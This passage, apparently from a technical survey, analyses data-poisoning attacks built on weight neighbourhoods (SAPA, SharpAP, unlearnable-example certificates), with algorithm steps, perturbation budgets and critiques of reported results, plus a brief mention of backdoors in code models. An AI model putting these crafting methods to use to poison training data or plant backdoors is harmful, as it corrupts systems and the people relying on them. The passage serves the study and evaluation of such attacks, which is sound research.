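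He and colleagues distinguish the sharpness of Q from the sharpness of the ordinary training loss, but this version of their attack uses the sharpness of the training loss. It takes the same uphill step as SAM, then changes the data instead of the weights. This could plausibly still help, though for a different reason than minimizing the worst-case Q would. If the noise keeps the training loss low across a neighborhood of weights, a victim that ends up nearby can fit its data without learning much from the pictures.

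The mismatch is greater for noise that the attacker optimizes to raise a model's loss. The model classifies the altered images as members of other classes, and a new model trained on them learns misleading patterns. The SAPA version of this attack maximizes the loss over both the weights and the pixels. But the attacker wants a high loss, so the worst nearby weights for the attacker would be those that keep it low. A true worst-case version would minimize the loss over the shift in the weights and maximize it over the pixels.

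Suppose noise C gives a loss of 5 at the surrogate and between 1 and 9 across the ball, while noise D gives a loss of 4 at the surrogate and between 3.5 and 4.5 across the ball. Maximizing over both weights and pixels selects C because its loss peaks at 9, whereas the worst-case rule selects D because its lowest loss is 3.5 rather than 1. The algorithm can therefore favor noise that depends heavily on the exact weights, which is the weakness SAPA is meant to correct. He et al. still measured an improvement with this version, so something other than protection against a worst case must explain it.

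### Retraining in every round

SharpAP follows the three-level objective more closely than SAPA's targeted attack does. Its usual surrogate is a recommender that represents every user and product by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The product of a user's and a product's embeddings gives the score for recommending that product to that user. Xie and colleagues start with initial histories for the fake users and repeat these steps:

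1. Train the surrogate on the real users and the current fake ones.
2. Compute the gradient of Q at the trained weights and take one step uphill to θ\* + v̂.
3. Calculate how changes to the fake histories would affect Q at the shifted weights, and adjust the histories to lower it.
4. For each fake user, keep only the products with the highest resulting values, up to a fixed number.

Q measures how low the chosen product ranks for real users. The fake histories affect Q only through the training in step 1, so the attacker has to work out how changing a history would change the trained weights. The algorithm holds the shift v̂ fixed during this calculation. Step 4 is necessary because a history is a list of products, which the attacker can't change by small amounts, unlike pixel values.

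Retraining keeps the ball centered on a model that has learned from the current poison. SharpAP also lowers Q directly at the shifted weights, rather than replacing it with the alignment of two gradients. It adds little computation because the attacks it builds on already retrain their surrogate in each round, and SharpAP adds only one gradient computation. In one timing, crafting took 483 seconds with SharpAP and 465 without it. The increase would be larger for an attack that used a fixed surrogate, since it would also have to add the retraining.

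The same scheme works with other attack goals. Xie and colleagues promote a product to one group of users but not another by replacing Q with a loss that rewards high scores in the first group and penalizes them in the second. The uphill step then searches for nearby models on which this combined goal fails.

### A bound for victims inside the ball

Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the attack should transfer. Let θᵥ be the victim's weights, and let ℓ again be the upper limit on Q's curvature. If the victim lies within distance ρ of the surrogate, then:

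Q(θᵥ) ≤ Q(θ\*) + ρ‖∇Q(θ\*)‖ + ½ℓρ²

The proof takes two steps. First, a function whose curvature is at most ℓ can't rise more than ½ℓ‖v‖² above its straight-line approximation, where v = θᵥ − θ\*. Second, that approximation rises by v·∇Q(θ\*), which is at most ‖v‖‖∇Q(θ\*)‖. Since ‖v‖ ≤ ρ, the bound follows.

An ordinary attack lowers only Q(θ\*). Xie and colleagues argue that SharpAP also lowers ρ‖∇Q(θ\*)‖, which they call local sharpness, and so reduces the bound on the victim's attack loss. But this term measures the slope of Q at the surrogate, not its curvature. Curvature enters the bound through ½ℓρ², and SharpAP doesn't estimate ℓ.

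The surrogates for poisons A and B lie at two places on the same attack-loss surface, so a value of ℓ that holds for the entire surface must be at least 400, the curvature around A. Setting ℓ = 400 and ρ = 0.05 adds 0.5 to both bounds. If both surrogates are at their minima, the bounds are 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, although B's actual worst case is 0.325. An attacker who chose the poison with the lower bound would pick A, the fragile poison.

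If both surrogates stop 0.01 from their minima, the slope is no longer zero, and the bounds are 0.82 for A and 0.811 for B. B's bound is now slightly lower than A's, but still far above B's actual worst case of 0.336. With a separate ℓ for each ball, ℓ would be 20 around B and the bound would be exactly 0.336. The bound thus supports looking for weights with a low attack loss and a gentle slope, but with a single ℓ it can't show that one poison leads to a flatter region than another.

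The bound also depends entirely on the assumption that the victim lies inside the ball of radius ρ. Xie and colleagues defend this by noting that different recommenders learn embeddings from the same interactions, so their solutions shouldn't be arbitrarily far apart. But they don't measure the distance, and rotating all the embeddings together can move the weights a long way without changing any scores. If the victim is farther away than ρ, the inequality still holds with the actual distance in place of ρ, but the curvature term grows with the square of that distance. With ℓ = 400, that term is 0.5 at a distance of 0.05 and 200 at a distance of 1, which is far too high for the attacker to predict from the bound whether the poison will work.

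## What worst-case crafting gains in experiments

An attacker can't use the bound to determine whether a poison will work on a real victim, so the case for worst-case crafting depends on training victims and counting successes. He and colleagues did this for all three families of attack. They made each poison on a ResNet-18 surrogate with ρ = 0.05, then trained victims from random weights for 160 epochs. They repeated the targeted and backdoor attacks 50 times and the tests of unlearnable examples five times. In further tests, they trained victims differently, for example with SAM or Adam.

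### Gains over the ordinary attacks

The natural baselines for SAPA are the attacks it modifies: gradient matching, Sleeper Agent and the error-minimizing noise of the original unlearnable examples. Values in the table are percentages. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Attack | Setting | Measure | Ordinary attack | SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | CIFAR-10, 1% poisons, 16/255 | Success | 72.9 | 80.1 |
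| Targeted | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Success | 62.1 | 86.8 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Success | 31.5 | 49.3 |
| Error-minimizing noise | CIFAR-10 | Victim's accuracy on clean images | 21.2 | 10.9 |

The targeted attack gained 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 16/255, and 24.7 points on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. Weaker poisons may leave more victims near the boundary between success and failure, where a slightly more robust poison can change the outcome. The backdoor attack's gain of 17.8 points, also at 8/255, fits this explanation. But the dataset or the type of attack changed along with the budget, so these figures don't isolate the budget's effect.

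In the last row, lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so SAPA's noise reduced the victim's accuracy almost to chance. The ordinary noise had already made the model useless for most purposes, which limits the practical value of the improvement. The victim's 21.2% accuracy under the ordinary noise is close to the roughly 20% in the original work on unlearnable examples, so the baseline looks sound.

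The targeted results support only the claim that matching the gradient at the shifted weights worked better than matching the gradient at the surrogate itself. None of the results directly confirms the worst-case reasoning, because neither the targeted nor the unlearnable version of SAPA minimizes the worst-case attack loss.

### Victims with another architecture

A ball around a ResNet-18's weights contains only other ResNet-18s, so the method gives no particular reason to expect gains on very different networks. A Vision Transformer, for example, cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, whereas a ResNet slides small filters across the image. With a Vision Transformer as the victim, SAPA raised backdoor success from 24.7% to 26.3%, a difference that could easily be chance over 50 repetitions.

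It's harder to say how much SAPA gains on VGG11, a convolutional network with a simpler layout than ResNet-18, because the paper reports two very different success rates for the ordinary Sleeper Agent attack on VGG11 at 16/255. The rate is 85.8% in its main backdoor results and 31.9% in its architecture comparison. The largest possible improvement is 14.2 points if the first figure is right and 68.1 points if the second is.

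The lower figure seems more plausible for poisons made on a ResNet-18. Sleeper Agent's original success rate at this budget was 85% when surrogate and victim shared an architecture, and other attacks usually succeed much less often when transferred to VGG11. The higher figure would make sense if the surrogate in that test was also a VGG11, but He and colleagues name ResNet-18 as their surrogate. Until the discrepancy is resolved, it's best not to rely on the VGG11 results as evidence of transfer between architectures.

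### The size of the neighborhood

He and colleagues also repeated the targeted attack with five radii:

| Radius ρ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 76.5 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 77.5 | 69.3 |

As ρ approaches zero, the shifted gradient approaches the ordinary one and SAPA becomes gradient matching. The result at ρ = 0.01 therefore lies between gradient matching's 72.9% and the 80.4% at ρ = 0.05.

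If ρ is too large, the shift takes the surrogate too far. The straight-line estimate gets worse with distance, and a large step can reach weights that no longer fit the training data, so the attacker prepares for a model that training would never produce. In the earlier example with a curvature of 100 along one weight, ρ = 0.05 changed the gradient from (1, 1) to about (1, 4.5). With ρ = 0.5, it would become about (1, 36). The poison would then act almost entirely on the second weight, although the original gradient was equal for both.

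With a radius of 0.5, SAPA did slightly worse than ordinary gradient matching did in the main comparison, so a badly chosen radius can erase the whole benefit. The default radius of 0.05 wasn't the best value in this test, so the main results don't come from picking the most favorable radius. However, the 1.7-point difference between 0.05 and 0.1 is too small to tell which is better.

Xie and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they varied SharpAP's radius between 0.005 and 0.2 on a recommender. The smallest radius performed about as well as the attack SharpAP builds on, and a moderate one worked best. They also attribute the decline at large radii to models moving too far from what ordinary training would produce. But the best radius for an image classifier may not suit a recommender, because the effect of moving the weights a given distance depends on their number and scale.

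### One neighborhood or several surrogates

SAPA can be combined with an ensemble of surrogates, the older way to improve transfer. When He and colleagues ran SAPA with eight surrogate architectures instead of one, targeted success rose from 80.0% to 87.1%, and crafting took about ten times as long.

The sharpness step added 7.2 points to gradient matching and required only one extra gradient, while the other seven architectures added 7.1 points and increased the time tenfold. An attacker with little computing power should therefore try the sharpness step first. One with more could do both, because the ensemble still helped when combined with SAPA. The other architectures may expose weaknesses in the poison that small shifts of one network's weights miss.

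However, all the poisons in this test used SAPA, so it doesn't directly compare SAPA with an ensemble. Although He and colleagues also plot ensembles without SAPA, the figures above don't show how much eight architectures would add to plain gradient matching. The gain might be larger without SAPA, because an ensemble's benefits may partly overlap with SAPA's.

### How firm these numbers are

The choice of target images adds a lot of noise to any average success rate. Of the 900 gradient-matching attacks by Xu and colleagues, more than half always worked and about a sixth mostly failed. This spread implies a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points between attacks, so an average over 50 randomly chosen attacks would have a standard error of four or five points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about six.

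By that measure, SAPA's 7.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 is only slightly larger than one standard error if the two attacks faced different targets. If they faced the same targets, much of the noise cancels and the comparison is more reliable. SAPA's success rates for what looks like the same configuration are also reassuringly close, at 80.0%, 80.1% and 80.4%, provided that they come from separate runs. The 24.7-point gain on CIFAR-100 would be about three standard errors even with the greatest possible variation between independent attacks.

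Gradient matching's baseline success rate differs by 17 points between its original paper and the tests by He and colleagues, which is more than twice SAPA's gain on this dataset. The fair comparison for SAPA's 80.1% is therefore with the gradient-matching result in He and colleagues' own experiments, where both attacks faced the same training procedure.

We also can't tell from an average which additional targets SAPA flips. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets, because an average mixes these with images that almost any poison can flip. A gain of seven points could come from flipping borderline targets or ones that gradient matching could hardly affect. The second would be far more worrying for someone who wants to protect a particular image.

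He and colleagues also report different baseline values for error-maximizing noise, the type of unlearnable example that raises a model's loss, in their main results and their table with error bars. SAPA's improvement here was already hard to explain, and the conflicting baselines make its size uncertain too.

An independent rerun could settle these points, but none appears to have been published. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) objects that SAPA's shift depends on a particular model and dataset, and may not help if the loss function changes. The objection is reasonable, since the attacker computes the shift from one loss at one set of weights, but it is about the method's design and doesn't contradict any of the measurements.

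Other groups have mostly adapted the idea to new kinds of model. For example, *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, by Chang, Huang and colleagues, applies it to models that process program code. The trigger for a backdoor in these models is often a fixed piece of dead code, which never affects what the program does. Fixed triggers transfer well between models and datasets but are easy to detect, while triggers adapted to each program are harder to detect but transfer poorly between datasets. This work shows that other researchers find the idea useful, but it can't confirm SAPA's results on images.

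### Small effects on recommender systems

SharpAP provides more substantial evidence from outside image classification. Xie and colleagues tested it on film ratings from MovieLens, visits to places from Gowalla and book purchases from Amazon. They added one fake user for every 100 real ones and gave each at most as many products as a real user has on average. For MovieLens, that means about 60 fake users with up to 38 films each. They averaged results over ten runs with different target products, initial fake histories and random seeds.

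The surrogate was usually WRMF, the embedding-based recommender described earlier. The victims were a newly trained WRMF and four other recommenders. BPR learns to rank products a user has chosen above products the user hasn't. LightGCN blends the embeddings of users and products that are linked by past choices. SGL and SimGCL each add another training task to this kind of graph model.

Each run targeted five randomly chosen products. The hit rate is the percentage of real users who see at least one of them in their top 20 recommendations. The results below are for RevAdv, an existing attack, on MovieLens with and without SharpAP.

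| Victim | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.34 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 |

On LightGCN, adding SharpAP to RevAdv raised the hit rate, the fraction of users shown a target film, from 0.0491 to 0.0642. Compared with no attack, RevAdv alone added 0.74 percentage points and the combination added 2.25, so SharpAP roughly tripled the attack's effect. The change in the number of users is modest: of the 6,014 real users, about 251 would see a target film without any attack, 295 with RevAdv and 386 with both. On SGL and SimGCL, even the combined attack reached fewer users than recommending 20 films at random, which would show a target film to about 3% of them.

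The effects are smaller still on Amazon, which has 91,599 products. The attacker registers about 526 fake users alongside the 52,643 real ones. On LightGCN, about 83 real users see a target book without an attack, compared with 90 under RevAdv and 99 under SharpAP.

SharpAP's gains across victim models fit the idea that ordinary poisons overfit to their surrogate. It beat RevAdv by only 5% on WRMF, the same type of model as the surrogate, but by 30% on BPR and 31% on LightGCN. BPR also trains on a different loss from the surrogate's, so in this case the benefit persisted despite a change of loss function. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that BPR's ranking loss has sharper minima, which would make it more sensitive to small changes.

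The improvements are also consistent. Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to five existing attacks and tested each on five victims and three datasets, and the hit rate rose in all 75 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because many share the same data and surrogate, but random variation alone would be very unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. Single comparisons can be less convincing. For instance, the 0.40-point gain on WRMF is no larger than the spread Xie and colleagues report for RevAdv's result.

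As with SAPA, some of the reported numbers need careful reading. Xie and colleagues write that SharpAP improves RevAdv's hit rate on BPR and WRMF by 48% and 27%, but those figures compare SharpAP with no attack. The improvements over RevAdv are the 30% and 5% given above.

The test with LightGCN as the surrogate has a more serious problem. SharpAP's average hit rates on WRMF and BPR match those with the WRMF surrogate to the fourth decimal place, which would be unlikely for poisons made on different models. The hit rate for SimGCL without an attack also changes from 1.52% to 2.42%, although the choice of surrogate can't affect an unpoisoned recommender. Someone may have copied values between the tables, so this test is weak evidence that SharpAP works equally well with another surrogate.

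If the remaining values are correct, poisons made with SharpAP on WRMF surprisingly reached more of LightGCN's users (6.42%) than those made on LightGCN itself (6.08%). With RevAdv alone, the order was the usual one (4.91% for WRMF and 5.32% for LightGCN). Matching the victim's architecture may therefore matter less than how the attacker uses the surrogate, but establishing this would take a clean rerun.

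In the group attacks, large percentage gains can come from small effects. Xie and colleagues tried to promote films to women but not to men, and measured the difference between the two groups' hit rates in the top ten. For unpopular films on WRMF, they report that SharpAP improved RevAdv by 600%, with the difference rising from 0.14 to 1.05 percentage points. SharpAP improved nearly all the group results, but with the DDSP attack on LightGCN, the difference for unpopular films fell from 0.40 to 0.30 points.

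SharpAP also kept part of its advantage when the recommender had a defense. PamaCF, the strongest of three defenses on BPR, trains the recommender against disturbances to its embeddings and adjusts their size for each user. PamaCF lowered RevAdv's hit rate in the top ten from 1.25% to 1.19%, and SharpAP's from 1.81% to 1.46%. This roughly halved the gap between the attacks, but SharpAP still did better against the defended recommender than RevAdv did against an undefended one.

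Xie and colleagues also plotted the attack loss around trained surrogates to check that SharpAP makes it flatter, and the surface does look smoother. However, they describe moving the weights along two random directions in steps far larger than the attack's radius of 0.05. The surrogate has at least one weight for each of the 9,246 users and films in MovieLens, so even the closest point on their grid would lie about 70 units from the trained weights, more than a thousand times the attack's radius. The plot suggests that the attack loss varies less over long distances with SharpAP, but it has no points inside the neighborhood where SharpAP looks for the worst model.

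## Random weight noise and certified neighborhoods

SAPA and SharpAP prepare a poison for the one nearby model that looks worst. An attacker can instead shift the surrogate's weights at random many times and lower the average loss of the resulting models. Let ε be a random shift that changes each weight by a normally distributed (Gaussian) amount with standard deviation σ. For small σ, the average loss is approximately:

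E[L(θ + ε)] ≈ L(θ) + ½σ² × (the sum of L's curvatures along all the weights)

The slope's effect averages to zero because a random shift is as likely to go downhill as uphill, so only the effect of curvature remains. Averaging over random shifts can detect sharpness that the one-step method misses. In the earlier example, where the loss rose by 0.1v₁ + 100v₂², an uphill step of length 0.05 missed the steep second direction and raised the loss by only 0.005. Random shifts of about the same length raise it by 0.125 on average.

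In a large network, though, a short random shift moves the weights very little along any particular direction. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and with shifts of length 0.05 the same steep direction would add only about 0.00000002 to the average loss. The noise has to be large in every weight to have any effect, which makes the whole shift very long. With σ = 0.25, its length is about 0.25 × √11,000,000 ≈ 830, more than 16,000 times SAPA's radius. Averaging therefore prepares the poison for much more distant models than SAPA does.

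### Crafting with noisy weights

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, by Wang, Xue and colleagues, uses this average to make unlearnable examples. The person who alters the images is a data owner, and the opponent is anyone who trains on them without permission. The method extends error-minimizing noise, the original kind of unlearnable example, by adding random noise to the surrogate's weights:

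minimize over θ and δ: E[L(θ + ε; D + δ)]

The algorithm alternates between the surrogate and the images:

1. Hold the images fixed and train the surrogate on a few batches (ten for CIFAR-10). For each batch, raise the weight noise in steps of 0.05 up to σ = 0.25, and average the loss over 100 random shifts at each level.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the image noise to lower the loss under the same rising weight noise, with either one or ten random shifts per level. Keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.
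3. Repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 10% of the altered validation images.

Like SAPA's version for unlearnable examples, this lowers the training loss L and never measures the attack loss Q.

All images of a class share one noise pattern, because training didn't converge well when each image had its own. Crafting took about 40 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 with weight noise up to 0.25, compared with about 15 GPU-minutes with noise up to 0.05. At 0.3 and above, training didn't converge in a reasonable time.

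### From 1,000 noisy models to a bound

Wang and colleagues also want an upper limit on how accurate a model trained on the altered images can be. They take a surrogate trained on these images, add Gaussian noise to its weights, and measure its accuracy on clean test images. They do this 1,000 times and sort the results. If they reported the accuracy that 90% of the noisy models don't exceed, the result would describe only noise centered on the surrogate. To cover noise centered anywhere within distance η of the surrogate, they read off a higher quantile:

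q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and q is the desired probability. With q = 0.9, η = 1.0 and σ = 0.8, the quantile is Φ(1.28 + 1.25) ≈ 0.994.

The formula covers the worst case, in which all the accurate models lie on one side of the surrogate. Suppose a noisy model is accurate only when its noise along one direction exceeds 2.53σ, which happens in about 0.6% of draws. If the center moves 1.25σ in that direction, the noise only has to exceed 1.28σ, which happens in 10% of draws. However the accurate models are arranged, a move of this length can't raise 0.6% to more than 10%. So if 99.4% of the noisy models around the surrogate stay below a given accuracy, at least 90% of those around any center within η of the surrogate do too.

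Among 1,000 sorted results, the 0.994 quantile is roughly the sixth-highest accuracy. Correcting for sampling error at 99% confidence moves the bound up to the second-highest by the paper's formula. Once η/σ exceeds about 1.32, which is a radius of about 1.06 for σ = 0.8, 1,000 draws are too few and the method gives no bound. A million draws would extend that radius limit only to about 2.5, and 1,000 draws on CIFAR-10 already take about an hour on one GPU.

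Wang and colleagues report a bound of 13.72% for the new noise on CIFAR-10 at η = 1.0. But to make methods easier to compare, they add to most of their bounds the difference between a baseline surrogate's accuracy and that of the surrogate in question. The table removes this adjustment and gives all values as percentages, for η = 1.0 and σ = 0.8.

| Image noise | Surrogate trained with weight noise? | Surrogate's own accuracy | Reported bound | Bound before adjustment |
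|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | No | 14.68 | 9.02 | 13.74 |
| Error-minimizing | Yes | 9.96 | 15.17 | 15.17 |
| New, one shift per level | Yes | 10.08 | 13.59 | 13.71 |
| New, ten shifts per level | Yes | 10.64 | 13.72 | 14.40 |

The actual bound on accuracy for the new noise with ten shifts is 14.40%. The adjusted figures are meant to show how far accuracy can rise above the surrogate's own, which is a reasonable comparison, but they don't limit accuracy itself.

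The first two rows have similar image noise, so the difference between them comes largely from how the surrogate was trained. With surrogate training held fixed, crafting the images against ten random shifts lowers the bound from 15.17% to 14.40%. Wang and colleagues also used weight noise to train new surrogates on the finished images. Before adjustment, these surrogates give bounds of 13.39% for error-minimizing noise and 13.43% for the new noise, so the new noise no longer has an advantage.

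### What the bound covers

For any model within distance 1.0 of the surrogate, adding fresh Gaussian noise to the weights produces a model whose accuracy on the clean test set is no higher than the certified bound with probability at least 0.9. The certificate does not limit accuracy in the remaining draws, at most 10%, so it is weaker than a bound on every model within that distance.

The bound also doesn't apply to models without added noise, including the surrogate itself. In the first row of the table, the surrogate's accuracy is 14.68%, which exceeds the bound of 13.74% without contradicting the theorem.

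These noisy versions are far from the center. With σ = 0.8, a random shift of a ResNet-18's weights has a length of about 2,650, while the center moves by at most 1. Suppose accuracy is 60% wherever the first weight has moved by at least 1 and the other weights have together moved by less than 5, and 10% everywhere else. Almost every noisy model then has 10% accuracy, so the certificate gives a bound of 10%, even though moving only the first weight by 1 produces a model inside the certified radius with 60% accuracy.

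Heavy noise can also ruin a model's accuracy whether or not its training data was poisoned. Wang and colleagues observe that too much weight noise moves models away from both the clean and the altered data. A surrogate trained on clean images would be a useful control. If its bound at σ = 0.8 were also low, the noise would explain much of the apparent protection.

The idea of certifying accuracy over noisy weights comes partly from work on watermarks, which let owners prove that a model is theirs. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) tests ownership with a set of trigger inputs to which the marked model responds in a known way. The owner adds noise to several copies of a suspect model and takes the median accuracy on these inputs. The certificate bounds how far that median can fall if a thief changes the weights within a given radius. This works for watermarks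 because the owner adds the noise as part of the test. Someone who trains on unlearnable examples has no reason to add noise to the finished model, so a bound on noisy models doesn't limit the accuracy of the model they use.

### Recovering accuracy nearby

Wang and colleagues' own recovery attack starts from a model trained on altered images and fine-tunes it on 20% of the clean training set, pulling the weights back whenever they move farther than η from where they started. The attack therefore searches for accurate models inside the ball of radius η, whereas the certificate samples noisy ones at random.

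For the surrogate trained on error-minimizing noise without weight noise, the attack raised accuracy from below 15% to nearly 60% within η = 2.0. That radius is twice the certified one, so the result isn't exactly comparable to the 13.74% bound. But in a separate test on ordinary victims, Wang and colleagues found that most of the accuracy came back within η = 1.0, so accurate models can lie well inside a certified radius.

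The attack raised the accuracy of the surrogate trained on the new noise only from 10.68% to 12.98%. When it started from ordinarily trained ResNet-18 victims, it raised accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37% with the new noise and from 11.89% to 78.55% with error-minimizing noise. The surrogate was also trained with weight noise and the victims weren't, so most of its resistance came from its own training and not from the images. A model trained to tolerate random weight shifts hundreds of units long may hardly respond to a shift of length 2, even one that improves accuracy.

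The new noise still made recovery somewhat harder. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where accuracy reached 32.19% with the new noise and 43.01% with error-minimizing noise. This supports the idea that averaging over weight noise makes the image noise less dependent on exact weights, but the effect is far smaller than the comparison between surrogates suggests.

The attack also requires thousands of clean, labeled images. It shows that accurate models exist near the poisoned one, but nothing in ordinary training on the altered images directs the weights toward them.

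### Victims trained in other ways

Trained only on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, a new ResNet-18 reached 10.62% accuracy with the new noise and 11.89% with error-minimizing noise, compared with 94.90% on clean data. These results, like SAPA's 10.9%, are too close to chance to compare averaging with worst-case crafting on this benchmark. On CIFAR-100, the new noise was slightly less effective than error-minimizing noise, with victim accuracy of 2.62% compared with 2.49%.

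The differences are larger when the victim's training method changes. The table gives victims' accuracy on clean test images, in percent. One-pixel shortcuts, the third kind of noise, change a single pixel in the same way in every image of a class and require no surrogate.

| Victim's training | New noise | Error-minimizing noise | One-pixel shortcuts | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutOut (blanks out part of each image) | 12.05 | 14.42 | 57.69 | 95.18 |
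| MixUp (blends pairs of images and labels) | 24.66 | 17.79 | 32.99 | 95.21 |
| Fast AutoAugment (applies varied image changes) | 35.33 | 22.71 | 65.61 | 95.14 |
| Adversarial training | 85.03 | 85.06 | 10.45 | 84.97 |

The new noise is weaker than error-minimizing noise under MixUp and Fast AutoAugment, and adversarial training removes the effect of both noises. Averaging over weights during crafting doesn't make the noise robust to changes in the pixels. The certificate doesn't rule out these failures, because victims trained with these methods can exceed its bound without contradicting it.

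A study outside image classification found a more favorable result. In *UTOPIA*, He, Luo and colleagues (2026) made unlearnable versions of eight tabular datasets, such as customer and medical records, and tested both kinds of noise as baselines on four types of neural network. The noise crafted against random weight shifts left victims less accurate than error-minimizing noise did in all 32 comparisons. For example, it reduced a simple network's accuracy on a software-defect dataset from 85.07% to 58.76%, compared with 66.53% for error-minimizing noise. The comparisons aren't independent because they share datasets, but they are evidence from another group that averaging can help where there is more room for improvement.

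### Random noise on pixels

Stable error-minimizing noise also uses random shifts, but applies them to pixels instead of weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues designed it in *Stable Unlearnable Example* to survive adversarial training. An earlier method, robust error-minimizing noise, uses worst-case pixel changes both to train the surrogate and to adjust the image noise. The stable version keeps the worst-case changes for the surrogate but adjusts the image noise against random ones.

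They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with victims that used adversarial training within 4/255. Using worst-case changes in both stages left the victims with an accuracy of 46.72%. Omitting these changes when adjusting the image noise lowered accuracy to 37.90%, and using random changes in that stage lowered it further to 30.26%. Crafting time also fell from 22 hours to six. When they used worst-case changes only for the image noise and not in the surrogate's training, accuracy rose to 88.28%, almost the level reached with clean data.

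Liu and colleagues suspect that image noise overfits to worst-case changes because those changes vary too little. The same could happen with weights, since SAPA adjusts its noise against one weight shift at a time, while averaging exposes the noise to many. But a result about pixels can't establish this for weights, and the benefit here also depended on worst-case training of the surrogate.

The choice of radius still matters when noise is crafted using random changes. When victims trained against changes of up to 4/255, noise crafted with a radius of 4/255 limited their accuracy to 31.92%, but a radius of 3/255 let them reach 62.09%. Transfer between architectures was also uneven. With noise made on a ResNet-18, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reached 77.85%, not far below its 83.27% on clean data.

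### Newer certificates

*UTOPIA* also contains a certificate based on Gaussian weight noise, for a linear classifier with two classes. It assumes that the data splits into a clean part and a poison part at right angles to each other, and that clean test examples contain no poison part. As the poison part becomes stronger relative to the clean part, training puts less weight on the clean part. If w is the vector of those remaining weights, the noisy classifier's accuracy on clean data is at most:

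Φ(‖w‖/σ)

With ‖w‖ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the bound is 54%, close to guessing. But a linear classifier without noise decides by the sign of its output, which doesn't change when all its weights shrink by the same factor, so very small weights that point in the right direction can still classify every clean example correctly. Large noise alone can also lower the bound to 54%, as it does for a classifier with ‖w‖ = 2 and σ = 20. Like the certificate for image classifiers, the bound applies to a randomized model that the victim probably won't use.

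Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, alter image pixels to raise an estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given data distribution. Their method does not use weight neighborhoods. It computes the estimate from how similar images of different classes are in a ResNet-18's internal representation. They prove that sufficiently small steps never lower the estimate. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

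This guarantee doesn't depend on the victim's weights or architecture, but it applies to the altered images. The data owner cares about the victim's accuracy on clean images, which the theorem doesn't limit. In experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 28.12% accuracy on clean ones, much higher than with the noise of Wang and colleagues, and adversarial training raised this to 74.5%.

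The method does better than error-minimizing noise when only part of the training set is altered, a case in which unlearnable examples usually fail. Training on half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimizing noise raised this to 92.51%, whereas adding it with the Bayes-error changes lowered it to 69.68%.

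## How many possible victims a neighborhood covers

SAPA, SharpAP and the weight-noise certificate all rely on neighborhoods around a surrogate's weights. One can train several models on the same poisoned data and compare their weights to see whether real victims end up in such a neighborhood.

### The distance between training runs

For *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on their altered CIFAR-10 images, each with its own random start, batch order and augmentation. They then compared the networks in pairs, weight by weight. The differences averaged −0.00000492, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

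A difference of 0.01 in one weight is small, but over a ResNet-18's 11 million weights it adds up to a typical distance between two runs of about:

0.01 × √11,000,000 ≈ 33

This distance is about 660 times SAPA's radius of 0.05 and 33 times the largest certified radius, 1.0. Because 0.01 is rounded, the distance could be anywhere from about 17 to 50, but even 17 is far outside both neighborhoods. SAPA's radius is small even compared with a single training step. He et al. start training their victims with a step size of 0.1, so a plain gradient step moves the weights by 0.1, twice SAPA's radius, if the gradient has length 1.

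Positive and negative differences cancel, so an average difference near zero doesn't mean the models are close. Two lists of unrelated random numbers, each with mean zero and standard deviation 0.007, would also differ by about zero on average, and their differences would have a standard deviation of 0.01.

### Does the noise cover other runs?

Wang and colleagues argue that their certificate still covers such models because it applies to Gaussian noise around every center within the certified radius. They point out that with σ = 0.25 and η = 1.0, this mixture has a lot of probability within 0.5 of the surrogate's value for each weight. Because the ten runs differ by only about 0.01 per weight, Wang and colleagues conclude that the certified set can include models from separate runs.

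The argument works for one weight at a time but not for all 11 million together. A random shift with σ = 0.25 is typically about 830 long, and its length varies by only about 0.2 between draws. A trained model at a distance of 33 from the surrogate is much too close to be a typical draw, and moving the center by up to 1 barely changes this.

The certificate leaves 10% of draws unbounded. Models within a distance of 33 from the surrogate make up far less than 10% of draws, so all of them could exceed the certificate's accuracy bound. Wang and colleagues also note that the noise gives every region of the weight space some probability, but this doesn't guarantee that the models in a given region fall under the bound.

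A larger radius would be hard to certify. With 1,000 draws, the radius can be at most about 1.32σ, so a radius of 33 would need σ ≈ 25, which is 2,500 times the typical difference in a single weight between two runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can confidently certify only small radii. They suggest varying the amount of noise by layer, since some layers may tolerate more than others.

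### Distance and direction

A model can behave like the surrogate even when its weights are far from the surrogate's. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, moved the weights of trained ResNet-20 networks towards random points as far away as another trained network, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed along the way. The recovery attack on unlearnable examples, however, restored most of a model's accuracy by moving its weights a distance of about 1, in a direction found by training on clean images.

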